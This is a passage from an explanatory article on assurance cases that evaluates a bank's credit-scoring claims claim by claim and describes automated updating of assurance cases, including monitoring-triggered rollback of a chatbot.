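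| The log is complete | A missing application would leave an unmatched credit report | The bureau's invoices match all 100,000 entries | The bank may have refused people before ordering a report |
| The approved model produced the score | The same model and figures should give the same score | The signed manifest and the re-run | The approved model may be unfair |
| The figures are true | They agree with the applicant's documents | The expert's reading and the matching text | The documents may be wrong or out of date |
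| The letter gives the main reason | If debts were the main reason, lowering them should matter more than changing the address | 13.7% with lower debts, 7% with a longer stay | Debts may matter in combination with other inputs, but the letter still omits the address |

The evidence refutes the fifth claim, so the bank's overall claim is false. Four of the five claims survived, but reporting that the bank was 80% right would be wrong. In the method Barrett and colleagues use, one false claim defeats every claim that depends on it, and a doubt nobody can settle leaves those claims unsupported. The bank could still defend the narrower claim that it applied its approved model to the recorded figures.

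Experts may also disagree about how much confidence the evidence justifies. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that no single number can express this confidence. Practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) mentioned a lack of guidance and the problem of deciding whether to trust the confidence assessment itself. The expert should therefore list each doubt next to the claim it affects, even if he also gives an overall figure.

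DNV warns that people often write assurance cases late and update them by hand, so the case no longer describes the system in use. In Zhao's approach, the claims in an assurance case can update automatically. In his example, monitoring detects a rise in a chatbot's factual error rate from 2% to 5%. The system alerts the engineers because the rate exceeds the 3% limit, and restores the previous version because it also exceeds 4%. Zhao presents this as a proof of concept and proposes that experts sign the judgements that no metric can capture.

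The bank could automate its own case using the hashes that show when an audit's conclusions have expired. When a hash changes, the claims that depend on it become unsupported. If the bank replaced its trees next month, the expert's finding about file 48,213 would still stand, because it concerns the old trees. But the bank would have to repeat the tests before using the same case to defend letters about the new ones.
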